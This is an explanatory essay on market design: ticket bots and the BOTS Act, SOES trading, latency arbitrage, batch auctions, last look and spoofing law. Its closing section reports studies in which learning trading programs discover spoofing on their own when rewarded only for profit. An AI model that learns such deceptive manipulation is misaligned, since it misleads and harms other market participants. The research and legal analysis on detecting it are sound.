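In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought cases against three ticket brokers. Those cases and a later complaint against the broker Elite Events give a fairly complete picture of the business.

1. The broker looks for events that will sell out. Elite Events had a "playbook" for this, according to the FTC (2026). It followed social media trends, subscribed to ticket sellers' alerts, tracked performers' popularity with analytics software and watched resale prices.
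2. The broker opens many accounts. The National Law Review's *The FTC BOTS Act* reports that the brokers in the 2021 cases allegedly had hundreds of Ticketmaster accounts in the names of friends, relatives and invented people, and hundreds of credit cards to go with them.
3. Software conceals the accounts' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, so that the orders don't all appear to come from one office.
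4. When the sale opens, a bot finds seats, reserves them, fills in the forms and pays, much faster than a person could. Many sites use CAPTCHAs, small puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Some bots can get past these, and brokers have also paid low-wage workers overseas to solve them.
5. The broker lists the tickets for resale, sometimes at once. Tickets for the 2007–08 Hannah Montana tour, with a face value of at most $64, sold out in about twelve minutes and then appeared on resale sites, in some cases for more than $2,000.

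The purchase limit does little against step 2. Interspace Music's *Ticket Broker Elite Events Settles FTC BOTS Act Allegations for $300,000* says the broker allegedly used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets for one Metallica concert, an average of 3.7 per account. Another broker, Key Investment Group, allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for a Taylor Swift concert, according to Particle News. That average was 5.6 per account, and the limit was six. Most of these accounts would have looked like those of ordinary fans to anyone checking them one at a time. To enforce the limit, a seller has to work out which accounts belong together, which the separate cards and concealed addresses make difficult.

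A 2016 report by New York's attorney general called ticketing a "fixed game". In its best-known example, a broker's bot bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden in one minute, despite a four-ticket limit. Fortune's *What New York's Attorney General Thinks About Ticket Bots* (2016) noted the report's finding that, on average, only about 46% of tickets were for the general public. The rest went to presales and industry insiders. At that rate, 10,800 seats in a 20,000-seat arena would never reach the public sale, so bots are only part of the reason fans miss out.

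Brokers can still take many of the remaining tickets. The three firms in the 2021 cases bought more than 150,000 tickets (Robertson, *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots*). Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller, has estimated that in extreme cases speculators get 90% of the tickets available for an event.

### Is the price to blame?

Many economists would say that bots are only a symptom of underpriced tickets. If tickets cost what they could resell for, nobody would bother to write a program to grab them.

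Ticketmaster tested this idea when it began auctioning some of its best seats in 2003. Bhave and Budish compared prices from its 2007 auctions, covering 576 concerts, with what tickets in the same rows later sold for on eBay. The fixed price of such seats averaged $145, which was $136 below the resale price, while the auction price averaged $274, only about $6 below it. The most experienced 1% of bidders did better than the rest but made only $19 a ticket.

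Bhave and Budish worried that brokers might use eBay to dump tickets they had failed to sell elsewhere, which would hide some of the brokers' profits. Excluding eBay sales from the last 30 days before each concert raised the average profit at auction prices from $6 to about $41, but didn't change the conclusion. These were the best seats, where underpricing is usually worst, so the gap for an ordinary seat was probably smaller.

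The auctions leave little doubt that low ticket prices make resale profitable, but low prices alone can't explain why so many more people now resell. Tickets were already underpriced in 1868, and they still were in the summer of 2004, when buyers resold roughly 5% of them. By 2011, Ticketmaster estimated the share at 20%. The two figures come from different sources, and bots don't account for the whole increase, because resale websites had also made it far easier to find a buyer. In the invented example, a broker can't profit from a $35 gap when getting each ticket costs $50, but can once that cost falls to $2.50.

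The records of Elite Events fit this account. According to the FTC, it exceeded the limit at over 2,400 events featuring more than 250 performers and collected over 86,000 tickets, about 36 per event. A broker would struggle to collect that many with people standing in lines.

Raising prices would also defeat the purpose of keeping them low. A performer who wants teenagers in the front row underprices tickets deliberately, and charging more would mean giving up that goal.

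Resale does have benefits. A fan who finds out about a concert late, and would pay $300, can buy from someone who would rather have the money. Leslie and Sorensen (2014), in *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, estimated this benefit with a model based on sales and resales of tickets to major rock concerts. Resale increased efficiency by 5% on average, but losses such as the effort people put into getting underpriced tickets offset a third of the increase, leaving a net gain of a little over 3%.

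Efficiency in this sense means that seats go to the people who would pay most for them. It counts as an improvement in the model when a rich latecomer gets a seat instead of a poorer fan who got up early, whatever the performer intended. Bots may also waste less effort than hundreds of people waiting overnight on a pavement, although sellers now spend money detecting bots and brokers spend money evading detection. The main harm from bots may be that the performer's discount goes to brokers.

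### The law against evading limits

The US Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in 2016. The Act prohibits getting around a ticket seller's security measures or purchasing rules. It also prohibits selling tickets if the person selling them knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained them that way. It applies to public events at venues with room for more than 200 people. The Act doesn't ban bots as such, so a program that bought two tickets for its owner and evaded nothing would seem to be legal. On many sites, though, the program would have to get past a CAPTCHA, which could itself be a violation.

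The maximum penalty is about $53,000 per violation, but for years the Act had little effect. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), the FTC had enforced it only once before 2025, in the group of three cases from 2021. The judgments came to more than $31 million, but the brokers couldn't pay that much and ended up owing $3.7 million, or about $25 for each of the 150,000 tickets.

In March 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to enforce the Act rigorously, and more cases followed. The penalties that brokers pay have remained small. Elite Events agreed in 2026 to a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics* reports that most of it will be suspended once the company pays $300,000, again because of its inability to pay. That is about $3.50 for each of the 86,000 tickets. The broker in the invented example, who clears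 $32.50 a ticket after paying for the accounts, could pay that penalty on every ticket and still keep $29 from each.

Key Investment Group, the firm in the Taylor Swift example, filed a court complaint in July 2025 arguing that the FTC's reading of the Act was unconstitutionally vague for resellers "who do not use bots" (Key Investment Group, 2025). The FTC sued the firm the next month, accusing it of using thousands of accounts to evade purchase limits. On April 29, 2026, a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss the FTC's case. *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the judge rejected the argument that the firm was immune because it used no bots.

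The ruling makes the Act more useful because a court doesn't have to establish whether a person or a program clicked the button, but it doesn't settle whether Key Investment Group broke the law. The judge also let the firm's constitutional challenge continue, and in May the FTC asked him to reconsider, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing at the end of June over which defences the firm could use.

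The case against Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, could matter more, because Ticketmaster can tell much more easily than the government which accounts belong together. The FTC and seven states sued in September 2025, alleging that the company chose to "turn a blind eye" to brokers because it can collect three fees on one ticket, one at the first sale and one each from the buyer and the seller at resale, as Claims Journal reported. Bhave and Budish noted the same incentive in 2017. They wrote that with resale fees of 20 to 25% of the full resale price, sharing brokers' profits was perhaps more lucrative for Ticketmaster than eliminating them.

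Ticketmaster denies breaking the law. According to Godoy (2026), in *Ticketmaster seeks to end US FTC's ticket resale case*, it argues that the Act applies only to resellers. The company also says that it has spent more on stopping scalpers than the rest of the industry combined, and that the FTC's reading could make anyone with several accounts on a ticketing site liable, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Scrutinizes Ticketmaster Efforts to Stop Resale Bots* (2025). On September 28, 2026, a court in Los Angeles refused to dismiss the case. On November 19, the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike out 10 of the company's 12 defences. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, reports that the FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028 and Live Nation one in October 2028.

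### What each remedy gives up

Auctions remove the broker's profit because tickets no longer sell at a low price. They roughly doubled performers' revenue from the seats Ticketmaster auctioned, but a fan who would have paid a broker $280 paid the band $274 instead. Budish says fans are unlikely to feel much benefit (AEA Research Highlights, 2023). Ticketmaster's auctions have almost disappeared. Bhave and Budish found none when they checked arena and stadium concerts in five large American cities in July 2017. They suspect that buyers prefer the convenience of a fixed price and find ticket auctions distasteful, which is consistent with the 1986 survey.

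A ballot keeps the price low and removes the advantage of speed. The seller accepts entries for several days and then draws the winners. Unlike a queue, a ballot doesn't reward keenness, since a fan who would have waited all night has the same chance as someone who entered on a whim. It also gives brokers a reason to enter many times. If 2,000 fans enter once each and a broker enters 2,000 times, the broker can expect half the tickets. Ballots therefore work best with a ban on resale or a check on who is entering. The musical *Hamilton* sold 46 seats a night for $10 by lottery and didn't allow the winners to resell them.

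Identity-bound tickets make extra accounts useless to a broker. After the trouble with the Hannah Montana tour, its star, Miley Cyrus, toured again in 2009 with tickets tied to the buyer's credit card, which the buyer had to show at the door. The price stayed low and nobody could resell. But a fan who falls ill can't give such a ticket to a friend or get a refund, so the seat may stay empty. At the 2012 London Olympics, which restricted resale, large blocks of seats were empty because corporate sponsors with tickets didn't turn up. Organizers could avoid much of this by refunding returned tickets and reselling them at face value, if the terms kept speculators from using the refund as free insurance.

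Britain has chosen to cap resale prices. The UK banned the use of bots to evade ticket limits in 2017 and the EU followed in 2022, according to Pearson's *Examples of rent seeking in economic theory*. The British ban evidently didn't solve the problem. Tickets for recent concerts by artists including Dua Lipa and Billie Eilish sold for up to five times their face value, the government said in Inquisitr's *UK fast-tracks ticket touting ban* (2026). On December 1, 2026 it promised to introduce a bill within weeks to ban resale for profit. Sellers could charge only the original price plus unavoidable booking fees, according to The News International's *UK to ban reselling live event tickets above face value* (2026). The law would also limit the service charges of resale sites, which might otherwise collect the difference, and sites that broke the rules could be fined up to 10% of their global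 turnover.

A resale price cap is easier to enforce than a ban on bots, because a few large resale sites are easier to watch than thousands of disguised accounts. Fans who can't attend would also get their money back. But people who decide late would find fewer tickets, since ticket holders have less reason to sell at face value. Some sellers would probably move to private cash deals, which is partly why the planned law covers social media platforms.

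A cap also doesn't slow down the software. A fan who values a $100 seat at $150 still gains $50 by getting to the front of the queue, so they have a reason to send an agent even if no broker can make a profit. If most fans did that, the tickets would go to those with the fastest agents, and a ballot with one entry per person would be a fairer way to sell them.

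## Fast traders and slow quotes in stock markets

Share prices move many times a second, but for a moment after each piece of news the old prices are still on offer, and the fastest trader gets a bargain. The first buyers of concert tickets get a similar bargain when a promoter leaves the price unchanged for weeks.

Most stock exchanges run an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell a share. Suppose the best offer to buy is at $10.00 and the best offer to sell is at $10.01. An investor in a hurry can sell at the first price or buy at the second. Many of these offers come from market makers, who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and make their money from the difference between the two prices, called the spread, which is one cent in this example.

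Anyone can trade at a market maker's quote until the market maker changes it. If a market maker offers to sell a share at $10.01 and news then makes the share worth five cents more, the offer is a stale quote, and whoever takes it profits at the market maker's expense. The rules allow this, but until the late 1980s few people could do it quickly enough to make a living from it.

### The SOES bandits

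In the 1980s, Nasdaq's dealers (its market makers) displayed their quotes on screens, and brokers mostly phoned them to trade. In 1984 the dealers' association, the NASD, set up the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which executed small investors' orders automatically at the best displayed price. Taking part was voluntary, and many dealers withdrew during the crash of October 1987, when small investors couldn't get through by phone. The NASD therefore made SOES compulsory for dealers in its larger stocks in June 1988. A dealer now had to honour a quote automatically for five orders of up to 1,000 shares each.

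According to GAO's *The Effects of SOES on the Nasdaq Market* (1998), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, day traders used SOES, a trading system meant for small investors, in a way nobody involved had expected. A few small brokerage firms gave their customers software that spotted dealers who were slow to update their quotes. In GAO's example, news leads most dealers to raise their quotes to $20.25 to buy and $20.50 to sell, but one inattentive dealer is still offering to sell at $20. A day trader buys from him automatically at $20 and sells to someone else at $20.25. The trader makes $250 on 1,000 shares, or $1,250 by getting five such orders in before the dealer reacts. Dealers called these traders "SOES bandits". By September 1995 they accounted for about 83% of the shares traded on SOES.

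Harris and Schultz (1998), in *The trading profits of SOES bandits*, found that the bandits often had less information than the dealers and made only a small profit per trade, but traded dozens or hundreds of times a week. Harris and Schultz thought the bandits succeeded because of their incentives, since a bandit kept his profits and bore his losses, while the people quoting prices for dealers were employees. Foucault, Röell and Sandås (1999), in *Imperfect Market-Monitoring and SOES Trading*, explain the bandits' profits without assuming a difference in skill or motivation. Watching the news takes effort, so no dealer does it every second, and a trader who looks only for lapses will find some.

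### Abuse or competition?

The dealers considered this an abuse of a service for small investors. FINRA's *SEC Approves Rules to Curb SOES Abuse* (1991), an NASD notice to members, objects to orders entered after news but before dealers have had time to absorb it, and to repeated trades with a dealer who has not yet updated a quote after most others have. The day traders replied that a dealer who displays a price should be ready to trade at it, and that dealers learned from their losses to keep their prices current.

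In 1988 the NASD banned "professional trading accounts" from SOES, which it defined mainly as accounts with five or more day trades in a day. Traders adjusted their activity to avoid meeting the definition, so in 1991 the NASD added vaguer criteria such as "excessive" short-term trading. It also gave dealers 15 seconds to update their quotes between trades.

Some of the traders sued the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, for approving these rules. In *William Timpinaro, et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Ginsburg, 1993), the appeals court agreed that bandits could raise dealers' costs and therefore spreads. But being "picked off" also has the benefit of making dealers update their prices sooner, and the court faulted the SEC for not measuring which effect was larger. It sent the ban back for further explanation, and the NASD later withdrew it.

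Economists who looked for wider spreads found little evidence of them. In January 1994 the NASD halved the maximum SOES order to 500 shares. Harris and Schultz (1997), in *The importance of firm quotes and rapid executions*, studied the 20 largest Nasdaq stocks around that date and found that SOES trading dropped dramatically while spreads stayed the same. Foucault and colleagues found no evidence of wider spreads in stocks with more SOES trading, but their comparison is hard to interpret because bandits preferred stocks with narrow spreads, where a round trip costs less. *Market Making with Costly Monitoring*, the later version of their paper, still reports only limited support for the dealers' claim. GAO reviewed six studies and concluded that none had separated the effect of the bandits from that of the period's many rule changes.

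Protecting dealers from trades at stale prices could even backfire. In the model of Foucault and colleagues, a dealer who can avoid such trades has less reason to follow the news, because he can wait for a rival to change a quote and then copy it. Automatic execution makes copying risky, because the first dealer to change a quote alerts the bandits that the other dealers' quotes are stale. Dealers then watch the news more closely and compete harder on price.

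The dealers also fought back informally. A 1996 report by the SEC describes programs called "bandit systems", which moved a dealer's quote after a SOES trade only if the order came from a firm on a list. It also cites an NASD examination that found SOES firms had made "enemies" and might struggle to trade with dealers they had picked off, so they used another Nasdaq system that hid their names until a trade was complete. Similar retaliation kept diamond dealers honest, but here firms could avoid it by trading anonymously. Some of the response was also self-serving. The NASD set up a telephone line for complaints about SOES trades but none for complaints about dealers who refused to honour their quotes, and it secretly set the 15-second delay at 20 seconds.

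The dealers eventually began monitoring their quotes automatically, and easy opportunities became rarer. SOES's share of Nasdaq volume fell from almost 8% in January 1997 to less than 5% in 1998.

### A race, step by step

Automation made dealers attentive, but it didn't end stale quotes. Even if every trader has the same software and sees the same news at the same instant, one trader's message still reaches the exchange first. Profiting by acting first on public news is called latency arbitrage. In the following example, one market maker offers 1,000 shares at $10.01 and bids $10.00, and nine other firms are watching.

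1. News arrives that makes the share worth five cents more. The midpoint between the two quotes was $10.005, so the fair price is now $10.055.
2. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer at $10.01. Each of the nine racers sends an order to buy it.
3. The ten messages reach the exchange within a few millionths of a second. The exchange handles them one at a time, in order of arrival.
4. If the cancellation is first, nobody trades. If one of the racers is first, it pays $10,010 for shares worth $10,055 and makes $45, and the other nine messages fail.

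If all ten firms are equally fast, each has a one-in-ten chance of being first. The market maker's expected loss is nine-tenths of $45, or $40.50, and each racer's expected gain is $4.50.

The market maker recovers the loss from ordinary investors through the spread. Let h be half the spread, which is what the market maker earns per share from an ordinary trade, and J the size of the jump in value. Suppose that k ordinary trades of the same size take place for each piece of news. Quoting then earns kh − 0.9(J − h) per share, while joining the racers earns 0.1(J − h). A firm that could do either will quote only if quoting pays at least as well, which requires

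kh ≥ J − h, or h ≥ J/(k + 1)

If the price jumps 5 cents and there are nine ordinary trades for each piece of news, h must be at least half a cent, which gives the one-cent spread in the example. With only four ordinary trades, the spread must be two cents.

This is a simplified version of the argument in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015). Neither the number of racers nor their speed appears in the final formula. If everybody's messages travel twice as fast, each firm still wins one race in ten and investors pay the same spread. But if a single firm buys a faster line, it wins every race and makes $45 per race instead of an average of $4.50, so the others have to buy one too. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm pays for speed and investors bear the cost through the spread.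 Firms have paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges.

### What the races cost

Cramton and colleagues looked for such races between two nearly identical products, a Chicago futures contract on the S&P 500 share index and a New York fund that tracks the same index. The two prices move together over a day, but they hardly do within a millisecond. If the Chicago price jumps, a fast trader can buy the fund in New York before its price catches up. According to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but its profitability stayed the same. This is what the formula predicts if traders get faster while the price jumps stay the same size. Cramton and colleagues estimate that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year.

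That is a small amount for such a large market, and other evidence from the same two products suggests the stakes are modest. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016) reports that trading quickly on a surprise in official economic news made roughly $19,000 per announcement in the fund and $50,000 in the futures, and that these profits hadn't grown as trading sped up.

Arbitrage profits do not always hold steady. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracked pairs of linked arbitrage trades on cryptocurrency exchanges. On Binance, the typical gap between the two trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10, and the profit per pair also fell. More competition is a likely reason, though the study offers this only as a hypothesis. The constant profits found in New York and Chicago, for one trade in one period, may therefore not hold in every fast market.

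Ordinary price records can't show what share of trading consists of races, because they omit the traders who lost. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026), for instance, counts an opportunity whenever the new midpoint is more than one cent beyond the previous quote. This measure would include the example above, but also a price jump that nobody raced to exploit.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained better data. They used a British regulator's legal powers to get every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for shares in the FTSE 350 index over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The messages include failed attempts to buy and cancellations that came too late, so the losers are visible. For the 100 largest companies, they found:

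| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |

About a fifth of races showed a loss for the winner when measured one second later, so winning did not guarantee a profit. In about 4% of races, the exchange's computers processed the winner's message first even though it had arrived slightly after a loser's.

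Latency arbitrage costs investors little per trade, but the total is large. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that it adds about 0.005% of a trade's value to the cost of trading outside races, or roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade. Investors were paying a little over £3 on such a trade through the spread, so eliminating the races would reduce that cost by about 17%. If the one exchange they studied is typical, the sums at stake in stock markets worldwide come to about $5 billion a year. The results also depend on how a race is defined. Under the broadest definition they tried, which allowed up to three milliseconds between messages, races made up 44% of volume instead of 22%.

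The same pattern may exist elsewhere, but few outsiders can check. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) shows that trades on Chicago's futures exchange often follow each other within a few microseconds. Its leading explanation is that traders are racing each other, but the exchange's public data omit the failed attempts that would confirm this. Investors may still be better off overall, because the automation that made the races possible also lowered trading costs.

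### Why goodwill would not help much

Before SOES, dealers were protected mostly by traders' inability to exploit stale quotes. A trader who noticed one had to telephone the dealer, and the call itself alerted the dealer to update it. The traders in the *Timpinaro* case also alleged that dealers routinely refused to honour their quotes by phone, in violation of Nasdaq's rules. The record of the dispute contains no evidence that traders had been sparing slow dealers out of kindness. The protection disappeared, without anyone having to become less scrupulous, because software let traders act faster and automatic execution prevented dealers from refusing trades.

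This leaves little goodwill to restore, and restoring it would achieve little unless nearly every racer shared it. Suppose one of the nine racers in the example decides on principle to leave stale quotes alone. The market maker now has a one-in-nine chance of cancelling in time, and its expected loss falls from $40.50 to $40.00. The firm that holds back gives up an expected $4.50 per race, most of which goes to its rivals. If eight of the nine hold back, the last one still wins half the time, and the market maker's expected loss is $22.50.

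The six firms that win most of the races might be few enough to agree on restraint and punish cheats if exchange trading weren't largely anonymous. A market maker usually can't tell which of them took a quote. Private bargains have worked when the two sides knew each other. For example, the 1991 SOES rules let a dealer waive the 15-second delay for a chosen broker, and Ginsburg presumed that the broker promised in return not to exploit the dealer's stale quotes.

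### Trading in batches

Cramton and colleagues want exchanges to hold an auction at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second, instead of processing orders one by one. All orders that arrive during an interval would go into the same batch auction and trade at a single price.

If the news in the example arrives halfway through an interval, the market maker has 50 milliseconds to cancel, which is ample time for a computer. If it still fails to cancel, the 1,000 shares go to the racer who offers the highest price. That competition pushes the price towards $10.055, so the market maker keeps most of the $45. A racer who is ten microseconds faster than the market maker benefits only if the news arrives in the last ten microseconds or so of the interval, which happens one time in 10,000.

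The arguments against batch auctions concern their effect on traders who aren't racing. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) argues that batch auctions may serve investors worse than a continuous market that works well, because traders have to wait and can't be sure their orders will trade. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters to a pension fund, but it could matter to a trader who needs to buy one share and sell another at the same time. Faster trading also doesn't always hurt investors. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) summarises a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange also lets market makers update their quotes sooner, and spreads widen only when news is frequent compared with ordinary trading (a low k in the formula above).

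Taiwan has come closest to a real test of frequent auctions, though by moving away from them. Its stock exchange had run auctions every five seconds since 2014 and switched to continuous trading on March 23, 2020. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer more than doubled after the switch and that spreads narrowed. Academic economists who compared the affected shares with others that hadn't switched found instead that market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, that fewer shares were on offer and that trading costs rose.

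The timing made a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. A sell-off had just wiped out US$340 billion of market value in two weeks (Taipei Times, 2020), and markets that recover from a panic usually become easier to trade in whatever their rules. The academic comparison deserves more weight because it allows for this, if the panic affected both groups of shares alike, and because Citadel Securities is a large market maker with a commercial interest in continuous trading. Even so, a result about five-second auctions may not apply to auctions fifty times as frequent.

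When *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed frequent batch auctions, major exchanges had still not adopted them as their main way of trading, although London's Turquoise platform held auctions at random moments every few seconds. Such auctions are a growing sideline in Europe. The EU's markets regulator found that open continuous trading declined between 2022 and 2025 as business moved to several alternatives, including frequent batch auctions. But the European auctions set their prices within the best quotes available at the time, so they rely on the continuous markets they compete with.

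### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This protects market makers because the exchange's own computer can change their quotes without delay, whereas a cancellation sent by a market maker has to go through the same coil as everyone else's orders. With IEX's "D-Limit" order, the computer moves the quote when prices on other exchanges suggest that a change is coming, before a fast trader's order leaves the coil.

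The SEC approved D-Limit in 2020. Citadel Securities challenged the decision in court and lost in 2022. Judge Walker, who wrote the court's opinion, described D-Limit as an attempt to prevent some investors from trading before others can know that prices have changed. The disadvantage is that an ordinary investor whose order happens to arrive as prices are changing will also find that the quote has moved.

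Other exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that take quotes, which protects market makers more directly. The SEC rejected one such plan, from Cboe's EDGA exchange, in 2020. A delay on one exchange can also worsen the problem on others. In a model by Brolley and Cimon, better-informed traders concentrate on the exchange without a delay. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) examines letting traders pay to go first instead of spending the money on speed, which some blockchains already allow.

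### Last look in currency trading

Currency dealers can still refuse a trade at the price they quoted, much as telephone dealers once could. Much currency trading happens directly between dealers and customers, and a dealer may show the same price on many platforms at once. Under a practice called last look, a customer who accepts a price is only requesting a trade, and the dealer has a short time, often a fraction of a second, to accept or reject the request.

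Being able to reject a request after a short wait protects the dealer from a stale quote, but the dealer can also abuse this ability. Suppose a customer asks to buy €1 million and the dealer waits a tenth of a second. If the euro rises by $0.0002, the customer would gain $200, so the dealer rejects the request. If the euro falls by the same amount, the dealer accepts and the customer loses $200. If both moves are equally likely, the customer loses $100 on average, apart from the spread. Rejecting requests after large moves in either direction would protect the dealer without this bias.

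In 2015 New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $150 million over a last-look system that rejected customers' orders that would have been unprofitable for the bank. The FX Global Code, which central banks and trading firms published in 2017, is meant to preserve the protection last look gives dealers while preventing its abuse. Under the code, dealers should tell customers how they use last look, use it only to check that a request is valid and its price still current, and generally not trade on the request while they decide.

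The code is voluntary, so it depends mostly on a dealer's reputation, and a breach is hard to spot. A customer who gets one rejection can't tell whether the dealer was avoiding a stale price or keeping a profit. To find out, the customer needs a record of many requests and how the price moved after each one. A large fund can compile this far more easily than a small business that buys euros twice a year.

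## Orders meant to mislead and market makers that withdraw

A currency dealer with last look can refuse a trade after quoting a price for it. An order on a stock or futures exchange binds the trader who placed it until they cancel it, which usually costs nothing and takes a fraction of a second. People who trade on what they see in an order book therefore expect the orders to be placed sincerely. They also expect market makers to keep quoting when prices fall fast. The US Congress wrote the expectation of sincere orders into law in July 2010, two months after many market makers had stopped quoting during a crash that lasted less than half an hour.

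### How a false order moves a price

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Traders call it layering when the false orders are spread over several prices. Suppose a trader wants to buy 1,000 shares at $10.00 while the cheapest offer is $10.01. Her order is one of those waiting at $10.00 in this invented order book:

| Price | Orders to buy | Orders to sell | Orders to sell, with hers added |
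|---|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| $10.02 | | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| $10.01 | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $10.00 | 2,000 | | |
| $9.99 | 2,000 | | |
| Total | 4,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 |

Other traders use programs that treat an excess of sell orders as a sign that the price will fall. Say they predict the next price as

midpoint + 2 cents × (B − S)/(B + S)

where B and S are the total orders to buy and to sell.

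1. At first B equals S, so the prediction is the midpoint, $10.005. Nobody wants to sell at $10.00.
2. The trader offers 9,000 shares at $10.02 and $10.03. She doesn't expect to sell any, because 1,000 cheaper shares are ahead of them. The prediction drops to about $9.994.
3. Selling at $10.00 now looks attractive. The programs sell 2,000 shares at that price, including 1,000 to her.
4. She cancels the false orders. She can then place false buy orders to help her sell at $10.01, for a profit of $10.

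Doing this 200 times a day would earn her $2,000. A large buyer could take her false offers during step 2, and she would then have to deliver shares she never meant to sell. Fast, free cancellation keeps that risk small.

Spoofing doesn't require software. *United States v. Gregg Smith* (Kirsch, 2025), an appeals court opinion, describes three former JPMorgan precious-metals traders who entered their orders by hand. One, Christopher Jordan, told the FBI he had spoofed partly "to outperform the algorithms". The exchange let the traders cancel orders freely and hid their names, and programs that reacted predictably to the order book were easy to fool.

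### From custom to crime

The metals traders used exchanges run by CME Group in Chicago. CME's rules already banned manipulation, and one of its officials testified that every order had to reflect a true intent to trade, but the manipulation rule didn't contain the word "spoofing". Jordan said he hadn't thought he was doing anything wrong. A former colleague of Gregg Smith and his boss Michael Nowak at JPMorgan said the two spoofed several times a day and taught him to do it too. When compliance staff told the traders to stop, the colleague heard Smith say, "There goes the business." Traders on that desk seem to have largely disregarded the convention, although their profits depended on outsiders who still believed in it.

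Section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform, made the ban explicit. It prohibits conduct "commonly known to the trade as" spoofing, which it describes as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Congress relied partly on traders' own understanding to define the offence.

In 2015, the futures trader Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under the provision. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) upheld the conviction. Coscia's program placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. Kirsch recounts that it cancelled the large orders after a set time, once the small orders had gone through, or as soon as anyone began to fill the large ones. That last condition makes the large orders hard to explain as sincere offers.

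JPMorgan agreed in 2020 to pay about $920 million over spoofing in metals and US government bonds. The Justice Department's *Former J.P. Morgan Traders Convicted of Fraud, Attempted Price Manipulation, and Spoofing* describes thousands of unlawful trading sequences over eight years. A jury convicted the traders Smith and Nowak in 2022, and an appeals court upheld their convictions and Jordan's in August 2025.

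The law firm Quinn Emanuel has criticised the 2025 ruling for treating spoofing as fraud. If anyone had accepted a spoof order, the trader would have had to honour it, and the people who traded with the defendants got the metal contracts they had agreed to buy or sell. The defendants compared spoofing to bluffing in a negotiation, which isn't fraud. The court replied that a spoofer misleads the whole market about supply and demand. The court has the better argument, because a spoof order persuades other traders by appearing binding, while the spoofer takes care to almost never have to honour it.

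### Telling a spoofer from an honest canceller

Honest traders cancel most of their orders too. A market maker who updates a quote has to cancel the old one, and does so thousands of times a day. Legally, whether an order is spoofing depends on what the trader intended when placing it. A trader who is willing to trade but will cancel if news arrives isn't spoofing.

A high cancellation rate is therefore weak evidence. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 accounts spoof and that all 20 cancel more than 95% of their orders, as do 400 of the 980 honest accounts. A regulator who investigates everyone above that rate will find one spoofer in every 21 accounts. Now suppose the regulator looks for large orders opposite a small one that disappear just after the small one trades. If 18 spoofers and only five honest accounts show that pattern, nearly four in five suspects are guilty. (These numbers are invented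 too.)

Prosecutors used this kind of comparison against Smith and Nowak. In 100 trading episodes, other traders filled 79.11% of the contracts in Smith's genuine orders and 0.18% of those in his spoof orders. Nowak's figures were 90.11% and 0.22%. Three former colleagues who admitted spoofing also testified, one of whom had seen Smith throw his glasses at the screen when somebody filled a spoof order. The jurors still reported a deadlock after a week, but they later convicted both men.

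### A program that nobody told to spoof

A learning program leaves no such testimony. Suppose a program like the Q-learning bidders described earlier can place and cancel orders and is rewarded only for profit. While experimenting, it happens to offer many shares for sale just before making a small purchase, and it pays less than usual. Its estimate of the value of that sequence rises, so it repeats the sequence more often. It can end up spoofing without being instructed to deceive or having any concept of deception.

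In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?*, Takanobu Mizuta (2020) trained a program in a simulated market and found that it learned manipulation as its best strategy, although its builder hadn't intended this. In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas (2023) modelled the conditions under which a market-making program would learn to manipulate an order book, and found such conditions in Nasdaq data. Neither study observed a program doing this in a real market, but both suggest that a program can learn manipulation just by seeking profit.

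The law is hard to apply to such a program. The clause of section 747 on trading near the market's close covers "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading, while the clause on spoofing mentions only intent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, said in its 2013 guidance that recklessness isn't enough for spoofing. A firm that trains a program on profit and never checks how it trades may be reckless without intending to cancel any particular order. Its legal position is much worse if its staff have seen the pattern and left the program running. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation avoids part of this difficulty because it also covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals, whatever the trader intended.

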